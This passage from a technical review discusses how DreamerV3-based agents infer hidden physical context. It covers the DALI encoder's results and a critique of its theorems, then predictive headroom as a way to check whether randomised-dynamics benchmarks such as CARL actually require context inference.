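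Across three groups of tasks, with five seeds each, Reinformed Dreamer matched or beat both DreamerV3 and Informed Dreamer in all but four environments. It took about 20% longer to train than DreamerV3. The privileged information was the current state, such as the agent's exact position when it could sense only a noisy altitude. The results show that labels can improve a recurrent world model without a second recurrent network. Lambrechts and colleagues did not vary the physics, so their results do not show whether this also works for mass or friction.

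*SkyDreamer* (2025) applies Informed Dreamer's approach to vision-based drone racing. Its DreamerV3 world model decodes privileged information from the recurrent state, and engineers can inspect the decoded values to find estimation errors without flying the drone again. A recurrent world model can therefore provide a readable estimate without a separate context encoder.

### An encoder trained without labels

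DALI, which Röder and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, needs no labels at all. It adds a small transformer to DreamerV3. The transformer reads a window of recent observations and actions and outputs a context vector ĉ of eight numbers. A forward model g, which exists only to train the encoder, uses ĉ to predict the next observation:

L_FD = E ‖xₜ₊₁ − g(xₜ, aₜ, ĉₜ)‖².

This loss covers only the next step, while CaDM's loss also covers later steps and backward predictions. With camera images, ĉ could reduce the loss by encoding speed, so ĉ can be useful without describing the context. The world model's own losses do not train the encoder.

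Some versions of DALI add a "cross-modal" loss, which ties ĉ to the RSSM's stochastic state:

L_cross = E ‖zₜ − W₁ĉₜ‖² + E ‖ĉₜ − W₂zₜ‖²,

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. The loss is low when a linear map can recover z from ĉ and another can recover ĉ from z. Röder and colleagues intend it to keep ĉ consistent with the world model and to prevent the encoder from outputting a constant. They use z instead of h because h also contains details of the particular trajectory. But z changes with every observation while the context stays fixed, so the first term also rewards ĉ for describing the agent's momentary situation.

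### Shallow and deep integration

DALI can pass ĉ to DreamerV3 in two ways. In shallow integration, only the posterior receives it:

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ, ĉₜ).

The context then reaches h through z, one step later. In deep integration, the memory update receives ĉ directly,

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ĉₜ),

and so do the decoder, the reward and continuation heads, the actor and the critic. Shallow integration matches concatenated-context Dreamer, and deep integration matches the cRSSM, with the inferred ĉ in place of the true c.

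The choice between shallow and deep integration matters most in imagination. As with the true context, shallow integration requires h to retain the information through an imagined trajectory, while deep integration does not. However, deep integration keeps ĉ fixed throughout the trajectory, so an imagined test push or surprise cannot refine or correct it. The actor can therefore learn the value of gathering information only through changes in h and z.

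Röder and colleagues report shallow integration in their main results because it performed consistently well. They suggest that limiting where ĉ enters keeps the world model from overfitting to noisy estimates. They also prove theorems in favour of a separate encoder, but these are about how much information ĉ contains, not how much reward the agent earns.

### DALI's results on Ball-in-Cup and Walker

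The main experiments use two tasks with ten seeds per agent. In Ball-in-Cup, the agent moves a cup to catch a ball attached to it by a string. Gravity and string length vary, with strings of 0.15 to 0.45 in training and 0.03 to 0.6 in the tests. In Walker, gravity and motor strength vary over the ranges that Prasanna and colleagues used. Training lasts 200,000 steps for Ball-in-Cup and 500,000 for Walker.

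Inside the training range, the encoder makes almost no difference. All agents scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on Ball-in-Cup and between 0.94 and 0.97 on Walker. The table gives interquartile means for conditions outside that range. In the mixed test, only one of the two parameters is outside its training range. Some baseline scores were calculated from the percentage gains that Röder and colleagues report.

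| Test | Domain-randomised Dreamer | DALI | True context, shallow | True context, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-Cup, features, extrapolation | 0.198 | 0.372 | 0.227 | 0.278 |
| Ball-in-Cup, images, extrapolation | 0.139 | 0.273 | 0.187 | 0.242 |
| Ball-in-Cup, features, mixed | 0.452 | 0.683 | 0.568 | 0.670 |
| Walker, features, extrapolation | 0.751 | 0.781 | 0.702 | 0.749 |

In Ball-in-Cup extrapolation, DALI scores 88% higher than domain-randomised Dreamer with features and 96% higher with images. These percentages are large partly because the baseline scores are low. The absolute gains are 0.17 and 0.13, and DALI still scores far below the about 0.95 it reaches in interpolation. On Walker with features, where the baseline already scores well, the gain is 4%.

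Röder and colleagues also report the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a random run of one agent beats a random run of another. A value of 0.5 means no difference. For DALI against domain-randomised Dreamer in Ball-in-Cup extrapolation, the probability is a little above 0.6, which they call moderate. The baseline would still win almost two in five comparisons, even though DALI's average score is nearly twice as high.

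Agents given the true context beat DALI in several tests outside the training range. In Walker extrapolation from images, concatenated-context Dreamer scored 0.777 and the better version of DALI scored 0.758. A true-context agent also scored highest in both mixed Walker tests, where DALI improved on domain-randomised Dreamer by only 1% to 6%. In the mixed Ball-in-Cup test with images, the cRSSM scored 0.625 and DALI scored 0.603.

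The cross-modal loss improved DALI's scores throughout the Ball-in-Cup tests but lowered them in most Walker tests. Röder and colleagues suggest that the loss suits the ball's pendulum-like motion, and that motor strength in Walker has a simpler effect that forward prediction alone can capture. They did not test this explanation separately.

### A larger robot

Röder and colleagues also tested extrapolation on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot with 56 sensor readings and 12 action dimensions, compared with 24 and 6 for Walker. Gravity and motor strength varied over the same ranges. After 600,000 training steps, the scores were:

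| Agent | Extrapolation score, features |
|---|---|
| DALI, deep integration with cross-modal loss | 0.389 |
| DALI, shallow integration | 0.326 |
| True context, shallow | 0.317 |
| True context, deep | 0.258 |
| Domain-randomised Dreamer | 0.220 |

On Quadruped, DALI outperforms domain-randomised Dreamer by 48% in its shallow version and 77% in its deep version, so the small gain on Walker is not typical of all walking robots. The deep version's advantage over the shallow one also reverses the earlier pattern, but only the deep version has the cross-modal loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of integration.

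### What the DALI comparison controls for

Model size is unlikely to explain DALI's gains. Domain-randomised Dreamer has 15.73 million parameters and the shallow version of DALI has 16.45 million, less than 5% more. Training times were similar because the simulator was the bottleneck, and every agent trained for the same number of steps on a given task. With ten seeds and no labels, this is a cleaner comparison than PrivilegedDreamer's.

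DALI has an advantage over the domain-randomised baseline because its best result can be picked from several versions, while the baseline has only one. DALI's best results come from shallow integration with the cross-modal loss on Ball-in-Cup, shallow integration without it on Walker, and deep integration with it on Quadruped. Choosing the best version after testing tends to inflate a score, though the Ball-in-Cup gains look too large for this to explain them fully.

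The published training procedure also starts every training sequence with an empty RSSM memory. An encoder might add less to the revised DreamerV3, which stores its recurrent states.

In Ball-in-Cup extrapolation, DALI outperforms even the agents given the true context, so more accurate knowledge of the context cannot explain its lead over them. Röder and colleagues suggest that the true-context agents overfit to the values they saw in training. Inferring the context from motion may avoid this problem, as it may have done for domain-randomised Dreamer on Walker. The extra attention over past observations could also help, whatever ĉ contains. A DreamerV3 agent with the same transformer but a different training loss would help separate these explanations, but the study does not include one.

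### Changing gravity and string length in imagination

Röder and colleagues tested how each of the eight numbers in ĉ affects the world model's predictions. They shifted one number at a time by one standard deviation, generated 2,500 imagined trajectories with the shift and 2,500 without, and trained classifiers to tell the two sets apart. The easier the sets were to distinguish, the more that number influenced the predictions.

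In Ball-in-Cup, the sixth number had the greatest influence. To see what it represented, Röder and colleagues let the ball swing in imagination with no actions from the agent. After they shifted the number, the ball stayed higher, as it would on a shorter string, and moved faster, overtaking the original ball in some frames. With features as input, the ball's velocity also peaked earlier and higher. They conclude that this number encodes gravity and string length together.

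That reading fits the physics. For small swings, a pendulum's period is 2π√(L/g), where L is the string's length and g is gravity, so halving the length changes the timing as much as doubling gravity does. An encoder given only the timing couldn't tell the two changes apart, just as the cart's motion reveals only the ratio of force to mass. But the ball's height also carries information about length, so a good encoder should be able to distinguish them.

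In Walker, the imagined robot originally stayed down after a fall. With the third number of ĉ shifted, it stood up and walked on, as if its motors had become stronger. Here the policy continued to choose actions, so the change in ĉ affected both the robot's imagined physics and its behaviour.

These tests show that DreamerV3's predictions respond to ĉ, and that the responses look physically reasonable. They do not show that ĉ tracks the true parameters, which would require changing gravity in the simulator and checking whether the sixth number changes by the right amount. The classifiers detect any systematic difference, physical or not, and the physical interpretation rests on a few example trajectories. Röder and colleagues also did not alter domain-randomised Dreamer's h in the same way, so the tests do not show that a separate encoder represents gravity better than an ordinary recurrent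 state.

### Tests by other researchers

In *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions*, Dai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested DALI's encoder outside Dreamer. They trained it and several alternatives on a simple simulated system with hidden damping, froze each encoder, and trained the same kind of prediction network on its output. The table gives the squared error of predictions 32 steps ahead.

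| Encoder | Training updates | Error (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues' method | 20,000 | 1.5 |
| CaDM | 20,000 | 2.3 |
| DALI | 20,000 | 89.3 |
| DALI | 160,000 | 45.9 |

DALI's error was 20 times CaDM's, even with eight times as many updates. DALI's context vector did contain information about the damping, which a probe recovered with an R² of 0.785, compared with 0.974 for CaDM. The prediction network was also using the vector, because predictions became worse when Dai and colleagues supplied one from a system with different damping.

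Dai and colleagues note that they adapted only DALI's context component and did not rank the agents by reward. In the full DALI agent, the RSSM's own memory can make up for an imprecise ĉ. The result still suggests that DALI's gains on Ball-in-Cup do not depend on especially accurate inference, and that a better encoder might increase them.

In the same study, separating a context vector from the description of the current scene lowered an RSSM's prediction error from 0.268 to 0.228 on a benchmark of colliding objects. Also training the model to predict one trajectory using the context from another trajectory of the same system lowered the error to 0.202. On a second set of scenes, with moving balls, the separation alone hardly helped (1.292 against 1.280), but the additional training reduced the error to 1.154. This training requires knowing which trajectories share a context, which is easy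 in a simulator and possible on a robot that records its own trials. The experiments measured only prediction, so they don't show whether a separate context vector improves control.

*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with an agent that trains a context encoder and a world model together. Both learn only from recorded data. DreamerV3 generalised poorly overall, but did better where the best policies for different contexts are similar, as when only a hopping robot's mass or a walker's friction varies. PrivilegedDreamer's results follow the same pattern, with a small gain on Walker and a large one on Sorting. However, the paper suggests that DreamerV3's policy may exploit errors in the world model, which an agent that kept collecting data could discover and correct. Some of the context encoder's advantage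 may therefore have nothing to do with inferring hidden physics.

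## Is there a theoretical reason to need a separate encoder?

Röder and colleagues say in the DALI abstract that they prove the encoder "essential for efficient context inference and robust generalization", but their proofs do not show this. This assessment comes from working through the proofs, not from a published rebuttal. If the encoder were essential, domain-randomised Dreamer would have a flaw that better training could not fix. A separate encoder may still be easier to train than a recurrent state, but that would be a practical advantage that only experiments can measure.

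### The bottleneck argument

DreamerV3's memory h has a fixed size and must support every prediction the model makes. Röder and colleagues argue that passing details, such as the ball's current swing and sensor noise, take up space in h that is also needed for the context. Information about gravity may be lost, or may take most of an episode to accumulate in h. DALI's encoder reads only a short window and extracts only the context, so h can be used to track the motion.

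The formal version uses mutual information. Let H(c) be the entropy of the context, which measures the uncertainty about c before any observation, and let H(c | x) be the average uncertainty that remains after observing x. The mutual information is the difference:

I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c | x).

For the cart that weighs 1 kg or 2 kg, H(c) is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A vector that always reveals the mass has 0.69 nats of mutual information with it, and a constant vector has none.

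The argument also needs the process to "mix", which means that events far apart in time become nearly independent. For any event A that ends by step t and any event B that starts at step t + K or later, Röder and colleagues assume

|P(A and B) − P(A) · P(B)| ≤ C · e^(−λK),

where λ is the rate at which the process forgets its past. They call this β-mixing, although textbooks use that name for a slightly stricter condition.

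Theorem 2 also rests on these assumptions:

- The context is continuous and stays constant within an episode.
- Similar contexts produce similar transition probabilities.
- Each observation is the state plus Gaussian noise.
- The agent explores enough that K steps give at least αK nats of evidence, on average, between any two contexts.
- No single step gives more than M nats of evidence.
- The encoder can approximate any continuous function, while the recurrent network has a finite number of parameters.

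The theorem has two parts. In the first, some encoder satisfies

I(c; ĉ) ≥ I(c; h) − ε(K),

where h is DreamerV3's memory and ε(K) shrinks like e^(−λK/2) as the window grows. In the second, a window of about log(1/δ)/λ steps, with about 1/δ² such windows for training, is enough to reach I(c; ĉ) ≥ (1 − δ) · H(c). Röder and colleagues give the example of δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, for which they suggest a window of about 64 steps. Theorem 5 makes the same comparison as the first part, but between DALI's own memory and DreamerV3's.

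### A window cannot hold more than the full history

The first inequality does not show that a separate encoder is necessary, because an encoder that always carried slightly less information than h would satisfy it. It shows only that a good encoder could nearly replace h as a source of context. An intermediate step in the proof gives a stronger inequality, with an extra term in the encoder's favour, but that term comes entirely from a separate lemma about DreamerV3's memory, and that lemma has its own problems.

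In general, the comparison runs the other way. The encoder computes ĉ from a window, the window is part of the episode so far, and processing data cannot add information about c. Therefore

I(c; ĉ) ≤ I(c; window) ≤ I(c; full history).

An ideal recurrent memory would match or beat any window encoder without storing the whole history. For the cart, it needs only the log-odds, a single number that it updates by addition after each push. If the agent pushes six times and then coasts for more than 50 steps, a 50-step window like the one in DALI's tests would contain only coasting, and the encoder would return to even odds. A memory that kept the log-odds would typically still give odds of 20 to 1 for the right mass.

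The theorem gives a different impression partly because it compares unequal networks. A large enough recurrent network can also approximate any continuous function of a history of limited length, and DALI's actual encoder is finite, a single transformer block with 256 units per layer and eight outputs. The recurrent network can do at least as well if both networks have unlimited capacity, and the theorem doesn't apply if both are finite.

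### Forgetting the state is not forgetting the context

Röder and colleagues take mixing to mean that a short window is enough, because the influence of old states fades quickly. But a constant context keeps distant observations dependent. Suppose the agent pushes the cart at every step. Let A be the event that the first 100 readings average more than 0.075 m/s, and let B be the same event for 100 readings much later in the episode. Each has a probability of one half. Both depend on the mass, so they almost always occur together, and P(A and B) is also about one half. Since P(A) · P(B) is one quarter, the gap between P(A and B) and this product stays near one quarter however far apart the readings are. The mixing assumption therefore fails whenever long stretches of observation reveal a fixed context, which is the case the theorem addresses.

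Mixing can hold separately for each value of c, but then longer histories help. If distant readings are independent once the mass is fixed, each one adds new evidence about the mass.

The rate of forgetting also does not determine how long the window must be. With the mass fixed, the cart's readings are independent from one push to the next, so this process forgets its past immediately. A typical run still needs six pushes to reach 95% belief, because each push yields only half a nat of evidence. Lemma 6 converts mixing into knowledge of the context only by adding a condition, α ≥ M√(2λ). At λ = 0.1, which Röder and colleagues consider typical of these control tasks, an average step would have to provide at least 45% of the maximum possible evidence per step, for every pair of contexts. Few real tasks are likely to meet this condition.

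### How fast uncertainty about a continuous parameter falls

According to Lemma 6, the entropy that remains after K steps is at most proportional to e^(−λK). Uncertainty about a continuous parameter falls more slowly. With K independent readings, each with standard deviation σ, the best estimate has variance σ²/K. Its standard deviation therefore falls as 1/√K, and each doubling of the data removes only 0.35 nats of entropy. A 50-step window leaves an error about 4.5 times as large as a 1,000-step episode does, so it misses substantial information about the parameter, though the extra precision may not matter for control.

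The exponential comes from the start of the proof, which replaces the continuous range with a finite list of values. It is correct for a finite list. For example, the chance of confusing a 1 kg cart with a 2 kg cart falls exponentially with the number of pushes. But the chance falls more slowly when the values are closer. Each push gives about 0.0002 nats of evidence for distinguishing 1 kg from 1.01 kg, roughly 2,500 times less than for distinguishing 1 kg from 2 kg. A continuous range always contains contexts that are closer still, so no fixed α can work for every pair. Given the limit on evidence per step, the exploration assumption therefore contradicts the assumption that similar contexts behave similarly. DALI's training used a finite list of 100 sampled contexts, but the tests used new ones.

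Lemma 6's inequality can still hold, because the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative and therefore below any positive bound. Even zero entropy leaves some uncertainty about such a quantity. For example, a Gaussian belief about gravity with zero entropy has a standard deviation of about 0.24 m/s².

This also weakens the guarantee that ĉ captures a fraction 1 − δ of the entropy H(c), because H(c) depends on the unit of measurement. Over DALI's training ranges, H(c) is about 2.3 nats for gravity, exactly 0 for motor strength and about −1.2 nats for string length in metres. Mutual information is never negative, so when only string length varies, an encoder that outputs a constant satisfies the bound. With length in centimetres, H(c) would be 3.4 nats, and the same encoder would not satisfy the bound.

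Another step in the proof, Lemma 7, connects good predictions to knowledge of the context. Röder and colleagues assume there that some function can recover c from ĉ with a small error, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Accurate prediction does not guarantee that such a function exists, because an encoder could predict the cart's motion perfectly from the ratio of force to mass without determining either one. Making the same assumption about h would lead to the same conclusion for h.

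### Does the recurrent state lose the context?

The claim that DreamerV3's memory falls short rests on Lemma 8, which states that H(c | h) ≥ κ · H(c) for some κ between 0 and 1. In other words, a fixed share of the uncertainty always remains. The proof treats h as a noisy channel of d numbers, each with variance at most V, and bounds the information it can carry by

B = (d/2) · ln(1 + dV/σ²).

It then multiplies B by a factor below 1 to represent compression, but doesn't derive that factor. The result, κ, is positive only if the reduced capacity is smaller than H(c). Otherwise κ is negative, and the lemma places no limit on what h can hold. This case is mentioned in the proof but not addressed. For a state of 100 numbers with V equal to σ², B is about 231 nats, while the entropy of gravity is 2.3 nats, so compression would have to remove 99% of the capacity before the lemma implied any loss.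 By the same formula, DALI's eight-number ĉ has a capacity of only about 9 nats.

Theorem 5 has a more basic problem, which is that its guarantee for DALI's memory depends on a reversed inequality. In DALI's deep version, ĉ feeds into the memory h, and the proof treats c → ĉ → h as a chain in which h gets information about c only through ĉ. In such a chain, h can have at most as much information about c as ĉ has, so the uncertainty about c that remains given h must be at least as large, H(c | h) ≥ H(c | ĉ). Lemma 9 states the information bound correctly but then writes H(c | h) ≤ H(c | ĉ). The guarantee might still hold, but this proof does not establish it. DALI's memory is also a finite gated recurrent unit, so any bottleneck that Lemma 8 established for DreamerV3 would apply to DALI as well.

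Both theorems assume deep integration, but the main experiments used shallow integration. Röder and colleagues point out that the encoder trains on the same windows in both versions, so any result about ĉ alone also holds for shallow integration. Theorem 5 does not carry over, because in the shallow version ĉ reaches h only through z.

### Fewer steps per example, not fewer examples

Röder and colleagues also conclude that DALI needs T/K times fewer transitions than DreamerV3, where T is the episode length and K is the window length. For 1,000-step episodes and 64-step windows, that is about 16 times fewer. But the comparison is between DALI and a hypothetical estimator that reads entire episodes, and both need about 1/δ² examples. The whole gain comes from counting K transitions per example for DALI and T for the other estimator, which could also read only the first K steps.

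DreamerV3 trains on 64-step sequences, the same length as the window in the example, rather than on entire episodes. The theorem's saving also doesn't reduce the time needed in the simulator. All windows from one episode share the same context, so learning how motion depends on gravity requires many episodes with different gravity. DALI's world model must also train on its own sequences, whatever the encoder needs.

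### What a separate encoder could still offer

Röder and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover the policy's performance, and later work from the same group suggests that more information about the context is not the right goal. In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) trained model-free agents with encoders that learn by predicting the next change in state. The hidden context could alter masses and lengths, and in some tasks could also reverse the motors or swap their control channels.

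Their best agent passes ĉ to a hypernetwork, which generates some of the weights in the dynamics model, policy and critic. In the four tasks they analysed, its ĉ had lower estimated mutual information with the true context than a plain encoder's ĉ, yet the agent earned more reward. In one task, its average ĉ vectors for different masses pointed in almost the same direction, while those for normal and reversed motors were well separated. Benad and colleagues explain that the mass hardly affected which action was best, so discarding it removed a source of noise from the policy's training.

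They also tested a recurrent agent trained on reward, without a separate encoder trained on prediction. Across 14 tasks, it scored 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the agent with the plain encoder, 0.79 for the hypernetwork agent, and 0.52 for a memoryless agent trained with domain randomisation. The recurrent agent had considerably more parameters, so the comparison does not control for size. The results still show that a recurrent state can perform as well as a simple dedicated encoder, and that much depends on how the agent uses the context.

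Benad and colleagues prove a sounder theorem about that use. When a motor may be reversed, the right action can depend on the product of the state and the context. A standard ReLU network that takes both as inputs computes a piecewise linear function, so it can only approximate the product (as closely as needed over a limited range), whereas a hypernetwork can represent it exactly. This is a reason to let the context change the policy's weights, but it doesn't justify a separate encoder, because a hypernetwork could take h as input instead.

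The practical case for a separate encoder has three parts:

- **Capacity:** A finite memory may drop the context when it has many other things to track, though this seems the least likely problem for a large h.
- **Optimisation:** DALI's transformer can compare any two steps in its window directly, whereas in the RSSM the older evidence must survive every update of h in between.
- **Training signal:** The encoder's loss rewards it for whatever improves its forward prediction. The RSSM's loss covers many predictions at once, and free bits can remove the incentive to store a small effect.

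PrivilegedDreamer offers some evidence for the second and third parts, since its separate LSTM learned more from the same labels than h did. However, a useful training signal does not require isolating the encoder from the world model's losses, which is what DALI does. *Contextual Latent World Models for Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the context encoder jointly with the world model and reports that this helps the encoder capture how the dynamics differ between tasks, rather than only tell the tasks apart.

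An experiment could separate these explanations by training four versions of DreamerV3 with the same data and the same total number of parameters:

| Version | Window encoder | Extra forward-prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | No | No |
| DreamerV3 with the loss applied to h | No | Yes |
| Encoder trained only by the world model's losses | Yes | No |
| DALI | Yes | Yes |

If the training signal matters most, training h with the encoder's loss should remove most of DALI's advantage. If optimisation matters most, the encoder should help even without its own loss. If capacity matters most, DALI's advantage should shrink as h grows. Repeating the comparison with several sizes of h would test this.

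Reward alone would not show whether h had lost the context. The researchers could also record one set of episodes, run every model on it, and train probes to estimate the true parameters from h, from ĉ and from the full history. The full-history probe would indicate how much information was available. If the probe on h did nearly as well but the agent still earned less reward than DALI, the problem would be how the agent used the context. Nijjer (2026) found a similar gap when DreamerV3 agents learned a series of tasks. When the replay buffer kept all the old data, the world model retained almost everything measurable about earlier tasks, but the actor's behaviour on them collapsed. That study used three seeds and concerned forgotten tasks, not hidden physics, but the same approach would show whether a separate encoder supplies information that h lacks or makes information h already has easier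 for the actor to use.

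## When does a test with randomised dynamics measure context inference at all?

Comparing DreamerV3 with and without a context encoder is informative only on tasks where the agent needs to infer the context, and randomising the physics doesn't guarantee that it does. Smirnov and colleagues propose checking this first by measuring predictive headroom, which is how much knowing the true context would improve one-step prediction. If headroom is close to zero, neither an encoder nor a recurrent memory can improve that prediction much.

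Their example is a grid world with a hidden wind that pushes the agent towards one wall. At the downwind wall, the wind hardly changes what happens next, because the wall blocks the push. The wind matters more on the open floor, but there the agent's position already gives a clue to the wind's direction. An agent near the east wall, for instance, has probably been pushed that way by an eastward wind. Even a model without memory can learn this association, so headroom can be low in both places.

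### Defining headroom

Headroom is the mutual information between the context and the next state, given the current state and action:

I(c; s′ | s, a) = E[ KL( T(s′ | s, a, c) ‖ T̄(s′ | s, a) ) ].

T is the true distribution of the next state in context c. T̄, the best prediction without c, is the average of T over contexts, weighted by how often each context is active when the agent takes action a in state s. The expectation is over the recorded transitions. The result, in nats, is the difference in average log loss between the best predictor that knows c and the best one that doesn't. If s is the full state, no model that reads the history can improve on T̄ by more than this, because the past can improve the prediction only by revealing c.

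Smirnov and colleagues compare headroom with two other averages of the same kind, both of which weight contexts by their prior probabilities:

- **Fixed-query variation** compares the contexts at a fixed set of states and actions, such as every cell of the grid equally.
- **Matched-query variation** compares them at the states and actions that the agent actually visited.

If fixed-query variation is high and matched-query variation is low, the agent mostly visits states where the contexts have similar dynamics. If matched-query variation is high and headroom is low, the visited states probably reveal the context.

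### A calculation with two winds

An agent is in a corridor of ten cells with a wall at the east end. Each episode is either calm or windy, with equal probability. The agent only turns on the spot. In windy episodes, the wind moves it one cell east with probability 0.8 at each step, unless it is already at the wall.

In an open cell, if both contexts are equally likely, the best prediction without the context is a 0.4 chance of moving and a 0.6 chance of staying. The two KL terms are

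windy: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.335

calm: ln(1/0.6) = 0.511,

with an average of 0.42 nats. At the wall, the agent stays put in both contexts, so both terms are zero. Nine of the ten cells are open, which makes the fixed-query variation 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.38.

Now suppose half the recorded transitions are calm and half are windy. Calm agents are in open cells 90% of the time, and windy agents are at the wall 90% of the time. Half of all transitions therefore take place at the wall, and the matched-query variation is 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21.

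For headroom, the weights on the contexts change too. Suppose that 90% of the transitions in each open cell are calm. The best prediction without the context is then a 0.08 chance of moving and a 0.92 chance of staying:

windy: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.08) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.92) = 1.537

calm: ln(1/0.92) = 0.083.

The weighted average is 0.1 × 1.537 + 0.9 × 0.083, or about 0.23. Open cells account for half of the transitions, so the headroom is about 0.11 nats, less than a third of the fixed-query variation.

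### Three measured environments

Smirnov and colleagues measured all three quantities in simple simulated environments:

- **Wind** is a small room divided into grid cells. The hidden context is the direction and strength of the wind along each axis.
- **Resistance** uses the same room, but each action fails with a hidden probability between 0 and 0.9.
- **Attractor** is a point moving on a plane while one of four hidden corners pulls it. The agent observes the point's position and velocity.

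They recorded 5,000 episodes in each setting, with actions chosen uniformly at random. The table gives the results in nats.

| Environment | Fixed-query variation | Matched-query variation | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

Wind and Resistance have similar headroom for different reasons. In Resistance, the contexts differ little anywhere, but headroom is still 93% of the matched-query variation. In Wind, the contexts differ a lot, but counting only the visited states and actions lowers this variation by 29%, and using the context weights found at those states and actions removes 88% of what remains.

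Part of the drop in Wind may come from uneven data. Episodes end when the agent reaches the goal, so a wind that blows towards the goal probably contributes fewer transitions. If a few contexts dominate the data, headroom falls even when the state carries no information about the context. Attractor doesn't have this problem because every episode lasts 50 steps. Its contexts differ equally everywhere away from the boundaries, which is why its first two figures are the same. The drop to 0.109 must therefore come mainly from information about the context in the state. The point starts at rest, and the effect of the pull accumulates in its velocity. By a rough calculation from the published settings, the pull's effect on velocity halfway through an episode is more than twice the typical effect of the random influences.

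### Resetting the state

To test whether the state was revealing the context, Smirnov and colleagues reset parts of it during episodes while keeping the context fixed.

| Reset | Wind headroom | Attractor headroom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 0.112 |
| Position only, every 10 steps | – | 0.143 |
| Full, every 10 steps | 0.411 | 0.473 |
| Full, every 2 steps | 0.723 | – |

A full reset gives the agent a random position and either a random direction (in Wind) or zero velocity (in Attractor). In Attractor, resetting only the position helped little because the velocity still contained evidence about the context. A benchmark that randomises only the position could therefore keep the clue that the reset was meant to remove.

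Resets also change which states the agent visits, so the increases do not isolate the effect of erasing evidence. In Wind, headroom with frequent resets (0.723) exceeded the original matched-query variation (0.620), which suggests that the agent also spent more time in states where the winds behave differently.

### Why low headroom does not rule out a useful encoder

These results come from three synthetic environments with known transition probabilities, and Smirnov and colleagues did not train policies or compare rewards. They point out that a context encoder can still make learning easier when headroom is low. In Attractor, a model without an encoder must learn how position and velocity together indicate the corner. An encoder that reads recent transitions might learn this from less data.

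Low headroom can also hide a need for context in several other ways:

- **Rare states:** Headroom is an average over transitions. An icy patch that a robot crosses in 1% of its steps contributes little, even if misjudging it causes a fall.
- **Rewards:** The formula covers only the next state, so it can miss a context that matters mainly for the reward, as mass does in PrivilegedDreamer's Sorting task.
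- **Adaptive actions:** Random actions contain no information about the context, but a trained policy's actions may. Suppose a policy has learned to push light carts with 2 N and heavy ones with 4 N. The force then reveals the mass, so headroom on this policy's data is zero, although the policy had to infer the mass to choose the force.

One-step headroom may also understate the value of context for long plans. In the earlier cart example, knowing the mass is worth about 0.11 nats when predicting the result of one push. After ten pushes from rest with no readings in between, the two possible speeds differ by ten times the measurement error, and knowing the mass is worth almost the maximum of 0.69 nats. For a plan of n steps, the relevant quantity is

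I(c; sₜ₊ₙ | sₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁).

This cannot exceed the uncertainty about c that remains given the starting state and the planned actions. A longer horizon therefore adds little if the context is already clear from the starting state. It can add much more if headroom is low because each step differs only slightly between contexts, as in Resistance. Such small errors can accumulate over DreamerV3's 15 imagined steps.

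### The CARL benchmark

The main Dreamer studies of hidden context use tasks from *CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer et al., 2021). The paper explains that researchers had been testing generalisation with their own modified versions of standard tasks, such as CartPole with different ranges of pole length, which made results hard to compare. CARL turns physical properties such as gravity, friction and mass into adjustable "context features". Researchers choose the training and test ranges and whether the agent can see the values.

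*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version that covers classic control problems, simulated robots, Super Mario levels and RNA design. This version has 145 context features, of which 99% affect the dynamics and 4% affect the reward. A feature counts as affecting the dynamics if changing it changes some transitions, but an agent may never visit the states where this happens, or those states may already reveal the context. Benjamins and colleagues acknowledge that observations can implicitly encode the context, in which case one policy may be optimal in every context, but they do not consider this a reliable way to generalise.

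Their own experiments gave mixed results when they showed agents the context. On Walker with varying viscosity, agents that saw the context learned faster and reached higher rewards. On Pendulum with varying length, average performance hardly changed. When gravity and pole length varied together, the agent without context did much better than it had in their other tests, and they suspect that the two effects cancel out. The equation for Pendulum shows how far this can go:

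new speed = old speed + [ (3g / 2l) · sin θ + 3u / (m·l²) ] · Δt,

where θ is the angle from upright, u the motor's torque, m the mass, l the length, g gravity and Δt the time step. Doubling both g and l leaves the gravity term unchanged but cuts the motor's effect to a quarter. The contexts therefore look identical when the motor is off and different when it is on, so headroom depends on the agent's actions as well as on the parameter ranges.

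Pendulum's equation also contains no noise. An agent that could read the state exactly could identify the value of gravity from even a tiny effect, and the mutual information for a continuous parameter could be infinite. Measuring headroom in a simulator like this requires first choosing a realistic noise level, then reporting it with the result.

Smirnov and colleagues cite CARL as a benchmark with randomised physics, but they did not measure headroom on its tasks. The tasks may therefore have left little to infer, which could explain why Prasanna and colleagues and Röder and colleagues found only small differences inside the training range.

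### Designing a fair test

A fair test would begin by measuring matched-query variation and headroom on each task. Smirnov and colleagues recommend also reporting how the data were collected, what inputs the predictor receives and how often each context occurs. If the inputs are camera images, both predictors should receive enough frames to show speed, because otherwise the comparison would not measure what the context adds to the full state.

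The test should also establish whether context matters for reward. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls a task "memory-improvable" if agents with more information about the state perform better, with other factors roughly equal. For hidden physics, the lower baseline would be an agent without memory trained on all the contexts, and the upper baseline would be the same agent with the true context as an input. Prasanna and colleagues had no such lower baseline.

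Keeping other factors equal is difficult. On Ant and Walker, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents given only positions outperformed memoryless agents given the full state, so the type of network mattered more than the missing information. They also found that changing the network's width or the number of parallel simulators changed the results. They recommend using the same general settings for every method on a task, while tuning settings specific to each method, such as the learning rate.

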